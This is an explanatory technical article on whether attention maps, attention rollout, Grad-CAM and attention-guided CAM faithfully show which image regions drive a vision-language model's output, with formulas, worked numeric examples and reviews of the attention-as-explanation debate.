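# Whether attention maps and Grad-CAM show which image regions cause a vision-language model's output

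## How vision-language models read images, and what it means for a region to matter

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and writes text, such as a description of a photograph or an answer to a question about a scan. Researchers and developers often explain the output with a heatmap laid over the image, and take its bright areas to be the parts the model relied on. Many of these heatmaps come from attention weights, which are numbers the model computes while producing each word. Others come from Grad-CAM, a method that combines a network's internal values with gradients, the rates at which an output score changes as those values change.

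An experimenter can test whether the bright areas of a heatmap caused the output by removing an object from the picture and comparing the model's output before and after. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (Wen, Madinei and Eckstein, 2026) applies this test to photographs of complex natural scenes. In the VLM whose heatmaps the paper examines, removing objects that scored high on attention and Grad-CAM maps tended to change the description less than removing low-scoring ones. Understanding how that can happen requires knowing how the model processes an image.

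### From pixels to words

One of the photographs in that study shows a white bird and a much smaller fishing rod. Suppose the photograph measures 1,024 by 768 pixels and the user types "Describe this image". Wen and colleagues took their heatmaps from Qwen3-VL, a family of VLMs with downloadable weights from the Chinese company Alibaba. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes three parts of the model: a vision encoder, a small connecting network called a merger, and a language model.

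The vision encoder cuts the picture into square patches. *ReLoop-UME* (2026), a paper that builds on several Qwen models, gives a patch width of 16 pixels for the version with 2 billion parameters, so the example picture yields a grid of 64 by 48, or 3,072 patches. The encoder turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes information between patches as it does so. The vector for a patch of background may therefore contain information about the bird next to it. The merger then compresses each block of two by two patch vectors into a single vector, called an image token, which has the same length as the vectors the language model uses for words. The example has 768 image tokens, each corresponding to a square of 32 by 32 pixels, so every token that covers part of a rod a few pixels thick also covers some of what lies behind it.

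The language model receives the image tokens and the tokens of the prompt (words or pieces of words) in one sequence. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes how the patch vectors in the older Qwen2.5-VL enter the context "like the embedding of any other token", where an embedding is the vector that initially represents a token. The language model then computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. In a process called autoregressive generation, the software picks one token, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. If the output contains "white bird", the two words come from separate steps, and "white" is part of the input when the model generates "bird". Anyone who explains a VLM's output therefore has to specify whether they are explaining one token, a short answer or the whole description.

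Vision-language models differ in the details of their design. Qwen2.5-VL uses patches 14 pixels wide, according to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025). *Counting Circuits* (2026) describes LLaVA-1.5, an older model, as a direct bridge between an image encoder called CLIP and a language model. In addition to the usual image input, Qwen3-VL takes features from three depths of the vision encoder and adds them to the image positions in the first three layers of the language model.

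### Attention and the residual stream

The language model in a VLM is a transformer, which keeps a vector for each position in the sequence. This vector starts as the token's embedding, and each layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They developed their account of how information moves through a transformer on toy models of at most two layers, but large models have the same basic layout. Much of a layer's computation happens at each position separately. Attention is the part that carries information from one position to another.

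An attention layer contains several parallel heads. Each head computes a query, a key and a value vector at every position. To process the latest position, the head compares that position's query with the keys of all positions up to and including it. Closer matches get larger weights, and the weights are positive and add up to one. The head averages the value vectors using these weights, transforms the average and adds the result to the residual stream at the latest position. Suppose that, just before the model writes "bird", a head gives a weight of 0.3 to an image token on the bird. The head's average then includes 0.3 times that token's value vector. A raw attention map shows such weights over the image.

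Elhage and colleagues point out that where an attention head reads from is separable from what information it moves. The attention weight describes only where the head reads. A position can have a weight of 0.3 and still contribute nothing useful to predicting the next word if its value vector contains nothing useful for that prediction. Later layers can also cancel what an earlier layer wrote. In addition, the residual stream at an image token often carries information about other tokens as well as its own patch.

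*ReLoop-UME* reports that Qwen3-VL-2B has 28 layers with 16 heads each, which makes 448 sets of attention weights for every token it generates. The newer Qwen3.5-2B has ordinary attention in only six of its 24 layers. The other 18 use linear attention, which keeps a running summary of the sequence instead of computing a separate weight for each earlier position.

### What a heatmap can mean

A saliency map is a grid of numbers over the image, meant to show how much each place mattered to an output. Someone who sees a bright spot on the fishing rod, beside the words "a fishing rod", could conclude three different things. The first is that the model read from that place, which is a claim about internal values such as attention weights. The second is that the map highlights the rod, which a person can check by outlining the rod in the image. The third is that the rod changed the output, so the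 text would have been different without it. Testing this requires running the model again on an altered image.

The bird-and-rod picture shows that an object a model describes can have little influence on the description. When Wen and colleagues erased the rod, human observers no longer saw fishing equipment, and one described a bunch of trash instead. The models often inferred the missing context from the rest of the image, and in some cases described the erased object as if it were still there. A map that highlighted exactly the rod would therefore have correctly located the object the words referred to, even though that object had little influence on them.

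*AnswerMap* (2026), which proposes its own heatmap method, separates these questions when comparing explanations of VLM answers. It classes attention as a record of routing, meaning where information came from. It then tests separately whether each map is bright where the model points when asked to locate something, and whether deleting the map's brightest region changes a correct answer. The paper also distinguishes necessary regions, whose removal changes the output, from sufficient regions, which produce the output alone. In a picture with two birds, each may be sufficient for the word "bird" without being necessary.

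A compact, tidy heatmap is also little evidence that the answer is right, though people may read it that way. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026), features of the attention pattern, such as how sharp or scattered it was, explained at most 8 percent of the variation in reliability. Masking the 30 percent of patches with the most attention nevertheless lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA and 11.3 in PaliGemma, another VLM. Masking any 30 percent of an image can lower accuracy, so the drop alone does not show that attention ranks patches well. It does show that a model can depend on the patches it attends to, even though the shape of its attention barely predicts whether it will be right.

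*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that led to the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger of a plausible but unfaithful explanation with a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a sensible-sounding explanation that is wrong about the model. They advise against having people rate faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

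Helping users make better decisions does not prove that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would do better with this system than without it, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. The temptation to assume faithfulness is, if anything, stronger with images, because a heatmap that covers the bird looks correct when the model writes "bird".

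Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heatmap as a claim that some inputs mattered more than others, which can be checked by erasing inputs. The check assumes that the parts of the input contribute independently, an assumption they describe without endorsing. They also want faithfulness to be treated as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies and a determined critic will always find a case where it fails. Users need to know how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or type of input.

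A region or object's causal importance is how much the output changes when an experimenter removes or alters only that part of the image. Wen and colleagues write the removal of an object *o* as do(*o* = ∅), where "do" marks an intervention rather than an observation. The size of the effect depends on what replaces the removed part and on which change in the output the experimenter measures. It also depends on the observer; the rod, for example, mattered more to people than to the models.

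Causal importance has a direction as well as a size, because a region can raise or lower the model's confidence in its answer. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) examined nine explanation methods on text models and on the visual question-answering models of that time. In many cases, removing the image regions with the largest attention weights made the model more confident of its original answer, so those regions had counted against the answer the heatmap was meant to explain. An attention weight is never negative, so it cannot show whether a region supports or opposes the answer. Raw attention was among the worst methods on this test, and multiplying it by its gradient helped considerably.

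### The dispute over attention in text models

The debate over whether attention weights explain a model's output began with text classifiers. In 2019, a typical classifier used a recurrent network to process the text word by word in both directions and build a vector for each word. A single attention layer then took a weighted average of these vectors, which the model used to make its decision. Researchers often displayed the weights as evidence of which words were responsible for that decision. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether the weights behaved as they should if this interpretation were correct, using classification, question answering and natural language inference tasks.

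If attention weights measure importance, they should agree with other measures of it. Jain and Wallace left out each word in turn, measured how much the output changed, and compared the resulting ranking of words with their ranking by attention. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which, when there are no ties, is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means none beyond chance. The average tau ranged from 0.05 to 0.44 across datasets. Gradients agreed with the leave-one-out results better than attention did on all but one dataset.

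Agreement between attention and gradients depended heavily on the encoder. The average tau was between 0.08 and 0.47 with the recurrent encoder, and between 0.48 and 0.84 with a simple encoder that processes each word separately. Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent network mixes information across words, so the attention weight on one word partly reflects its neighbours.

They also expected different attention weights to give different predictions. To test this, they shuffled the weights at random and searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the output nearly the same. In one negative film review, the original attention fell heavily on "waste". An alternative set of weights favoured "was", and the model's score was 0.01 with both sets. They found such alternatives for many texts in every dataset. The clearest exception was a task of detecting diabetes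 from hospital notes, where a few words identify the positive cases.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, applied a less demanding test. They left the words unchanged and asked only whether attention weights rank the inputs to the attention layer by their importance to the model's decision. They first set chosen weights to zero and rescaled the rest. Removing the item with the highest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one, but in their main recurrent models, neither removal changed the decision for 84 to 90 percent of test texts. They then removed items from the top of a ranking downward until the decision changed. In every model with an encoder that mixes information across words, ranking by gradient required fewer removals than ranking by attention in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the reverse. In models without such an encoder, attention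 did about as well as gradients, or better. They concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*, focusing mainly on the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the network that computes them and searched for a new set for each text separately. A review of 179 words has 179 weights to adjust and only one number to keep fixed, so it is unsurprising that many settings work. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that another possible explanation does not make the given one false.

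"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed four tests. The first set all attention weights equal. This barely reduced performance on two news datasets, which the paper then excluded because attention cannot explain a model that does not need it. The second retrained the model with different random seeds to show how much attention varies anyway. The third trained complete adversarial models to match the original predictions with different attention, but their attention could not be moved as far from the original as Jain and Wallace's alternatives. The fourth gave the attention weights to a simple network that sees each word without its neighbours. On film reviews, this network's F1 score (where 1 is perfect) was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from the adversarial model. On one medical dataset, though, the adversarial weights did as well as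 the originals.

In their reply, Wiegreffe and Pinter agreed that the correlation experiments were convincing. They also confirmed that, for some tasks, models with different attention can make nearly identical predictions, and wrote that this should give pause to anyone who wants attention to provide the one faithful explanation. They showed that trained attention weights carry information about which words are useful. This is a weaker claim than the one heatmaps are usually used to support, that the words with the most weight had the most effect.

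*Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) later argued that the negative results might not apply to tasks such as translation, because they came mostly from text classification, where attention barely improves performance. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questioned why anyone who wants faithful importance scores for inputs would use attention instead of saliency methods, which are designed to produce them.

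The results of these experiments do not apply directly to a VLM, which has many attention layers where the text classifiers had one or two. The inputs still mix, though, because image tokens exchange information before the language model receives them. Serrano and Smith also foresaw a difficulty with using flipped decisions as the test. A flip is a clear event in a classifier with five or ten classes, but almost any alteration may change some word when a model writes free text, so an experimenter has to measure how much the output changed.

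## How a raw attention map is computed

Every attention head in a VLM computes its weights with the same formula:

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d + M)

Each row of Q and K holds the head's query or key vector for one position in the sequence, and d is the length of each vector. Multiplying Q by the transpose of K gives a matching score for every pair of positions. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with d. The causal mask M adds minus infinity to a score when the key position comes after the query position, and zero otherwise. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides the result by its row's total, so later positions get a weight of zero. The entry in row i and column j is the attention weight from position i to position j.

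### From weights to a picture

Suppose someone wants a map for the word "bird" in "a white bird", and the photograph takes up 768 image tokens. The model predicts "bird" at the position of the word before it, so the relevant row of A is the one for "white". The row for "bird" contains the weights used to predict what comes after it. The map keeps only the 768 columns of the "white" row that belong to image tokens. Their weights add up to less than one because, as Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026) note in *WISH*, the head also gives some weight to text tokens.

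This yields 768 numbers for one head in one layer. Qwen3-VL-2B has 448 heads, and most published maps average over many of them. Averaging can hide a strong signal. If a token has a weight of 0.3 in one head and zero in the other 447, its average weight is below 0.001.

Many researchers then renormalise the map. Berger, Chechik and Dalal (2026), in *Look Where You Say You're Looking*, rescale the weights within the image when they study where VLMs attend. Wahba and colleagues rescale their finished map to run from 0 to 1. Either way, the map no longer shows how much weight the image received in total. Weights of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01 on three tokens produce the same picture as weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. *Patch-wise semantic enrichment via residual rotation for vision-language models* (2026), which normalises each map separately, warns against using the colours to compare how much models rely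 on the image in total. *CAR* (2026), a paper on discarding image tokens to save computation, also reports the share of the text's attention that falls on the image.

The order of averaging and renormalising can change which patch ranks first. Suppose one head gives an image's two patches weights of 0.8 and 0.1, while a second head puts little weight on the image and gives them 0.001 and 0.009. Averaging first and then renormalising gives the first patch 88 percent of the map. Renormalising each head first gives the second patch a narrow lead, because the second head then counts as much as the first.

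Finally, the software arranges the numbers in a grid and enlarges it to the size of the image. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, followed these steps in an audit of medical VLMs that answer questions about chest X-rays. Their main model, MedGemma, represents an X-ray as 256 image tokens in a 16 by 16 grid. They took the row of the last text token and averaged its image weights over all heads in layers 10 to 20. To compare the map with boxes drawn by radiologists, they selected the values above the 90th percentile, roughly the top tenth of the grid. For comparisons with more exact outlines, they enlarged their maps to 224 by 224 pixels, so each token covered a square 14 pixels wide.

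### Mapping image tokens back to pixels

The 768 image tokens of the example photograph form a grid of 24 rows and 32 columns. Counting from zero, token 500 is in row 15 and column 20, and covers the pixels from 640 to 671 across and from 480 to 511 down. Its attention weight applies to the whole square, so it does not show which of the four merged patches mattered.

Hutchinson, Mehdaoui and Madhyastha (2026), in *Attention-Guided Saliency Maps for Interpreting Visualization Literacy in VLMs*, project the language model's attention back onto the vision encoder's patch grid. If a model merges four patches into one token, the projection must either give all four the same weight or interpolate between neighbouring tokens. Interpolation produces the soft blobs seen in published heatmaps. A blob can appear to peak on a thin object such as the fishing rod even though the model computed only one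 weight for the rod and the background around it.

The shape of the grid can also vary. Of the four models that Berger and colleagues compared, InternVL3.5-8B uses a fixed 16 by 16 grid, while the grids of Qwen3-VL-8B, GLM-4.1V-Thinking and Nemotron-Omni depend on the image. The number of tokens does not determine the shape, since 768 tokens could form a 24 by 32 grid or a 32 by 24 grid. Software that uses the wrong shape will draw a scrambled map without reporting an error.

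Resizing the image before the model receives it also changes how much of the original each map cell covers. Berger and colleagues limited the longer side of their training images to 512 pixels. At that size, the example photograph has only 192 image tokens, each covering a square 64 pixels wide in the original. Sadanandan and Behzadan ran Qwen3-VL on an 8 by 8 grid to save memory. To average maps over many images, Berger and colleagues had to convert all grids to the most common shape, weighting each original cell by the area it shared with the new cell.

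### Choices that change the map

A map can also come from the vision encoder's own attention heads. In the models described here, the encoder processes the image before the language model reads the prompt, so its map is the same for every question and every word of the answer. The map therefore cannot explain why the model wrote "bird" at one point and "rod" at another.

Encoder maps also change with depth. *CAR* compares three encoder layers of InternVL3.5-8B on one image. The 1 percent of patches with the most attention received 4 percent of it at layer 10, 8 percent at layer 12 and 25 percent at layer 23. At layer 23, most of the attention went to a few attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention but carry little content relevant to the task.

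There is no standard choice of layers in the language model either. *CAR* averages over layers 13 to 19, and *Patch-wise semantic enrichment via residual rotation for vision-language models* averages over layers 11, 15, 19 and 23. Hutchinson and colleagues use every head and layer, while Berger and colleagues train their model with maps from two heads in layer 22. Sadanandan and Behzadan repeated their comparison with radiologists' boxes for nine groups of layers, to check that the outcome did not depend on the range they chose. Wen and colleagues do not specify which heads or layers they used for their raw attention maps of Qwen3-VL-4B, so readers cannot tell from the paper how much the result depends on that choice.

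The choice of row matters most for long outputs. The last position of the prompt predicts the first token of the answer, so its row suits a question that the model answers with a single "yes" or "no". In a description, that row covers only the first of many predictions, which may be the word "A". Berger and colleagues average the maps of all the tokens in one step of the model's written reasoning. *CAR* averages over text positions in general, which mixes the attention used for the answer with attention from elsewhere in the text.

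A researcher can get a map for every generated token without saving weights during generation, by feeding the finished text back in and running the model once, a procedure called teacher forcing. The causal mask prevents later tokens from affecting earlier rows, so, as Berger and colleagues point out, this pass recovers the same attention weights.

### Attention rollout

Averaging layers treats each one as if it read directly from the image patches. In fact, a layer reads vectors that earlier layers have already mixed. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input. They first average the heads in each layer to get one table of weights, W. They then compute

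Â = 0.5W + 0.5I

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It represents the residual connection, through which each position keeps its own vector. The rollout for a model with L layers is the matrix product

R = Â(L) · Â(L−1) · … · Â(1)

Each entry of R is the sum of the strengths of all paths from one input token to one final position. A path's strength is the product of the weights along it. Suppose the question word "rod" attends to an image token with a weight of 0.5 in the first layer, and the answer position attends to "rod" with a weight of 0.4 in the second. After both weights are halved, this path contributes 0.25 × 0.2, or 0.05. An ordinary attention map for the answer position would omit this path, because the answer position attends to the image token only through a word.

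Attention rollout treats attention weights as the proportions in which information mixes. It gives the residual connection and the attention output equal shares in every layer, treats all heads alike, and leaves out the value vectors and the layers' other computations. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore limits its claims to the propagation that rollout describes, which is not exactly how the model's internal vectors change.

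Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each input word in turn with an "unknown" token and measured how much the prediction changed. In the final layer, this change had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with raw attention weights and 0.71 with rollout. Raw weights from the first layer reached 0.69, so much of rollout's gain came from undoing the mixing of information between words in the layers after it. On DistilBERT, a larger pretrained model, they compared the maps with input gradients instead, and rollout raised the final-layer correlation only from 0.09 to 0.13.

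Those models had no causal mask. Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout will favour tokens near the start of the sequence in models that have one. For example, if three tokens each spread their attention equally over themselves and all earlier tokens, the third gives the first two equal weight in a single layer. After two layers of rollout, the first has 0.32 of the third token's weight and the second has 0.24. With more layers, the first token's share approaches one. If image tokens enter the sequence row by row, rollout will tend to favour the top of the picture for the same reason. Abnar and Zuidema advise correcting for the range of positions each token can attend to.

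Later work has adapted the idea or dropped it. *Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the weights between image and written reasoning by those between reasoning and answer, to trace how visual information reaches the answer through the reasoning. *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models* (2025) combines attention with gradients. It tried multiplying across layers but preferred adding because it "captured more interesting artifacts". That is a judgement about how the maps look, and does not show which version is more faithful.

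### What an attention weight leaves out

The last step of a language model gives every candidate token a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Suppose an attention head gives patch 1 a weight of 0.6 and patch 2 a weight of 0.1. Per unit of weight, patch 1's value vector adds 0.1 to the answer's logit and patch 2's adds 2.0.

| | Attention weight | Effect per unit of weight | Contribution to the logit |
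|---|---|---|---|
| Patch 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Patch 2 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.20 |

An attention map would show patch 1 as six times as important as patch 2, although patch 2 contributes more than three times as much to the answer.

*Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) reports that tokens with little attention can have very long value vectors. One remedy, proposed in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), is to transform each value vector as the head does, multiply it by its attention weight and use the length of the result as the measure. This accounts for the vector's size but not its direction, so a long vector may still have no effect on the logit of "bird" if it changes only the logits of other words.

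Gong and colleagues measure the effect on a particular word. In their method, the direct contribution of image token p is

c(p) = Σ α · (W_O W_V h_p) · u

where the sum runs over all heads and layers. Here α is the attention weight, h_p is the vector at the image token when it enters the layer, and W_V and W_O are the matrices with which the head forms the value vector and writes it to the residual stream. The vector u converts the result into the logit of the chosen word. A raw attention map keeps α and drops everything else. Gong and colleagues then set negative contributions to zero, so their map shows support for a word but not evidence against it.

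They compared the maps on Qwen2.5-VL-3B by deleting the highest-ranked pixels of 1,000 photographs and measuring how likely the model still was to produce its original text, on a scale where the intact image scores 100 and a blank one 0. A lower score means the deleted pixels had more effect. With 30 percent of the pixels deleted, the score was 73.5 for raw attention, 58.5 for rollout and 50.3 for direct contributions. They did not test random deletion, so the scores rank the maps but don't show how much better than chance any of them is.

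Attention weights also take less computation to obtain than some of the alternatives. A model normally adds up the weighted value vectors in one step and doesn't store each patch's contribution. *Phrase Grounding Aware Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) follows each patch's contribution through the model's layers, which requires a separate vector for every patch, so the direct calculation takes too much computation to be practical. Gong and colleagues avoid most of this computation by counting only direct contributions.

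Even a patch's direct contribution does not equal the effect of blocking it. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so when an experimenter stops the head from reading one token, that token's weight goes to the others. Suppose the remaining weight of 0.3 in the example falls on tokens that add nothing to the logit. The head's total contribution is then 0.26. Blocking patch 1 raises the weight of patch 2 from 0.1 to 0.25, which raises the total to 0.50. The answer's logit therefore goes up when the patch with the most attention is blocked, even though that patch makes a small positive contribution. Wahba and colleagues include this redistribution in their formula for estimating the effect of stopping a head from reading certain image tokens.

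Other computations also separate the attention weight from the output. Each layer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes one position at a time. Gong and colleagues leave the MLPs' output out of their map because it is difficult to assign to individual tokens, but an MLP can strengthen, reverse or discard the information from an attention head.

Information can also travel from the image to the answer through other tokens. Gong and colleagues cite earlier work that found these indirect contributions to be small. However, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, found a task that depends on them. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B a strip of panels, each containing a shape and a letter, and asked questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?" At the word "star", a few heads locate the matching panel. Other heads carry its location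 from that word to the position where the model answers, and a third group extracts the letter from the image.

When Gandikota and colleagues blocked the 16 heads that carry the location from reading the text, the model kept its original answer in only 7.8 percent of cases. When they blocked the same number of random heads in the same layers, the model kept its answer in 99.8 percent. The blocked weights connect one text position to another, so they are in the columns that a raw attention map discards. The map also leaves out the search for the star, because that search happens in the row for "star" and the map uses the row that predicts the answer.

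## How Grad-CAM and attention-guided CAM are computed

A raw attention map doesn't show how the information at each image location affects a particular output word. Grad-CAM and attention-guided CAM (AG-CAM) use gradients to estimate that effect.

### What a gradient measures

Suppose a model gives "bird" a logit of 5.000, and raising one internal value from 2.00 to 2.01 would raise the logit to 5.003. The gradient of the logit with respect to that value is the change in the logit per unit of change in the value, which here is 0.003 / 0.01 = 0.3. A backward pass computes the gradients for all the values in a layer together, using the chain rule to work from the output towards the input.

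A gradient describes the response to a very small change. Multiplying the gradient, 0.3, by the value, 2, gives 0.6, which is a first-order estimate of how far the logit would fall if the value dropped to zero. The estimate is exact if the logit depends linearly on the value, but it can be wrong for a change as large as erasing an object. *DEX-AR* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2026), a paper on heatmaps for VLMs, takes a high gradient to mean that disturbing the features would greatly reduce the model's confidence. This is true of a small disturbance, but only a removal test can establish it for a large one.

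The gradient of the logit with respect to an attention weight measures how much the logit changes per unit of that weight, which raw attention does not show. In the earlier example of two patches, these gradients equal the effects per unit of weight if later layers respond linearly. Multiplying each weight by its gradient then gives the patch's contribution to the logit and correctly ranks patch 2 above patch 1. However, the calculation treats each weight as if it could change alone, while the softmax makes the weights sum to 1, so changing one changes at least one other.

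### Grad-CAM in an image classifier

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed Grad-CAM for convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image, layer by layer. Each filter produces a feature map, or channel, a grid of numbers showing where the filter's pattern appears. In the last convolutional layer of VGG, a classifier of that time, the grid is 14 by 14.

Let y be the score of the class to explain, before the softmax, and let F_k be the feature map of channel k, on a grid with Z cells. Grad-CAM first averages the gradient over all the cells to get one weight per channel:

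α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂y / ∂F_k(i, j)

It then adds up the feature maps with these weights and sets negative totals to zero, an operation called a ReLU:

L = ReLU(Σ_k α_k F_k)

The table shows an example with two channels on a 2 by 2 grid. The average gradient is 0.8 / 4 = 0.2 for channel 1 and −0.4 / 4 = −0.1 for channel 2, so the bottom left cell gets 0.2 × 4 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.7.

| Cell | Channel 1: activation, gradient | Channel 2: activation, gradient | Grad-CAM before the ReLU | Each activation times its own gradient, summed |
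|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4, 0.8 | 0, 0 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Top right | 0, 0 | 2, −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Bottom left | 4, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

After the ReLU, the final map has two bright cells, 0.8 at the top left and 0.7 at the bottom left. Both gradients at the bottom left are zero, so a small change there would not affect the score. The cell is still bright because channel 1 is active there and affects the score elsewhere.

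Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer as the best compromise between meaningful features and spatial detail, and found that maps from shallower layers separated classes less well. They added the ReLU because locations with negative values probably belong to other classes, and without it the maps sometimes highlighted more than the target class. For one photograph of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM's map looked very similar to one made by covering parts of the picture in turn, and took far less computation. They also noted that y could be any differentiable output, including a word in a caption.

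The averaging comes from an older method called class activation mapping (CAM). CAM works only for networks that average each feature map over the whole grid and pass the averages to a single final layer. In such a network, every cell of a feature map has the same gradient, so averaging the gradients loses no information.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, showed that in other architectures, averaging the gradients can highlight places the network did not use. Their alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by its own gradient before adding up the channels, as in the last column of the table. They proved that for a convolutional network ending in one fully connected layer, the map's values are exactly the terms the network adds up to compute the class score. On ordinary photographs, Grad-CAM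 often highlighted larger, rounder areas than HiResCAM did. In one case, Grad-CAM highlighted only a potted plant, although the classifier had also used other parts of the picture.

### Grad-CAM in a VLM

To explain "bird" in a VLM's description, a researcher uses a score for that word in place of the class score, and the image-token vectors at some layer of the language model in place of the feature maps. If each vector has 2,048 components and the image has 24 rows of 32 tokens, this gives 2,048 channels on a 24 by 32 grid. Zuo, Li and colleagues (2026) reshape the vectors this way in *Diffusion-CAM* and then apply the original formula, including the averaging. Their models fill in many words in parallel instead of one at a time, so they use the sum of the logits of selected answer tokens as the score.

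The score for a word can be its logit or the logarithm of its probability. The gradient of the log-probability is the gradient of the word's logit minus the probability-weighted average of the gradients of all words' logits. If brightening a patch slightly would raise every word's logit equally, the logit of "bird" has a positive gradient there, but its log-probability has a gradient of zero because the probability of "bird" would not change. Most users want to know why the model produced one word rather than another, and the log-probability matches that question more closely.

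Bousselham and colleagues note that in a model with a causal mask, the image-token vectors stay the same while the model generates text. Grad-CAM maps of "white" and "bird" from the same layer therefore differ only in their gradients, which must be computed separately for each word. *GLIMPSE* (2025), which proposes another gradient-based map for VLMs, runs one backward pass per generated token, so a 40-token description takes 40 passes.

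Summing the scores of all the words would reduce this to a single pass, but would give a different map. If a patch has a gradient of 0.5 for "bird" and −0.5 for "rod", the gradient of the sum is zero and the patch disappears from the map. With separate maps, the ReLU removes the negative value for "rod" and keeps the positive one for "bird".

*Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (2025) warns that gradient-based maps become unreliable when they are computed for words that the model predicts mainly from its knowledge of language. In "a bunch of trash", for example, the model could probably predict "of" without the picture.

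Several of the reasons behind Grad-CAM hold for convolutional networks but not for VLMs. For example, applying Grad-CAM to the last layer of a VLM's language model would produce a blank map. The model computes its logits from the final vector at the latest position, so the image-token vectors that leave the last layer do not affect the logits, and their gradients are exactly zero. A researcher has to pick an earlier layer. Zuo and colleagues compared several, looking for a compromise between spatial grounding and the integration of image and text. However, a layer chosen partly because its maps highlight the right objects may not be the one whose maps best predict the effect of removing those objects.

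Averaging the gradients is also no longer justified, because a VLM does not average its image tokens before predicting a word. Its attention heads weight some tokens much more than others, so the gradients of a single component can differ in size and sign across the image. Averaging them produces the error in the worked example. HiResCAM's multiplication avoids this error, but Draelos and Carin's proof does not extend to a VLM, because many nonlinear layers separate the image tokens from the logits.

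In the original method, the feature maps had passed through a ReLU, so activations were zero or positive, and a larger activation meant that a pattern was more strongly present. The components of an image-token vector can be negative, and a negative component multiplied by a negative weight also gives a bright spot. A bright spot therefore no longer means that a helpful pattern is present. *TextCAM* (2025), which attaches text descriptions to such maps, reports that mixing information between tokens can also make Grad-CAM's channel weights less stable in some transformers.

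Researchers use the name "Grad-CAM" for different calculations in transformers. Bousselham and colleagues use a Grad-CAM baseline for VLMs that multiplies each component of an image-token vector by its own gradient, without averaging the gradients over the image, which makes it closer to HiResCAM. They also apply the ReLU before adding the components. If two components contribute 3 and −5 at one token, applying the ReLU first gives 3, while adding first gives −2, which the ReLU turns into zero. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, instead treat the heads of the last attention layer as the channels, so their Grad-CAM does not use the token vectors.

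Post-processing can change a map further. Zuo and colleagues add four stages that filter noise, dim the background and subtract the map of repeated words such as "the". One stage reduces values below a threshold by up to half. This makes objects stand out more, but the threshold comes from the map's own statistics, so the stage adds no new evidence about what the model used.

### Attention-guided CAM

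In *Attention Guided CAM*, Leem and Seo (2024) developed AG-CAM for vision transformers that classify images. These models add a class token to the image patches and compute the class scores from that token's final vector. Leem and Seo observed that existing attention-based maps often peaked sharply on plain background. They attributed the peaks to the softmax, which exaggerates differences between matching scores, and replaced it in the map with a sigmoid, 1 / (1 + e^−x).

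For each head h in layer k, let X_kh be the class token's matching scores before the softmax, and A_kh the attention weights after it. The map for a class with score y is

L = Σ_k Σ_h sigmoid(X_kh) ⊙ ReLU(∂y / ∂A_kh)

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The ReLU here acts on the gradient in each head separately, so evidence against the class in one head cannot cancel evidence for it in another. The software then drops the class token's own entry, arranges the remaining 196 numbers in a 14 by 14 grid and enlarges it to 224 by 224 pixels.

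Leem and Seo's gradient runs from the class score back along the class token's residual stream, through the multilayer perceptron in each layer but not through the attention of later layers, so it captures only what the class token receives directly from a patch. If information moves from a bird to a neighbouring patch before the class token receives it, AG-CAM attributes it to the neighbouring patch.

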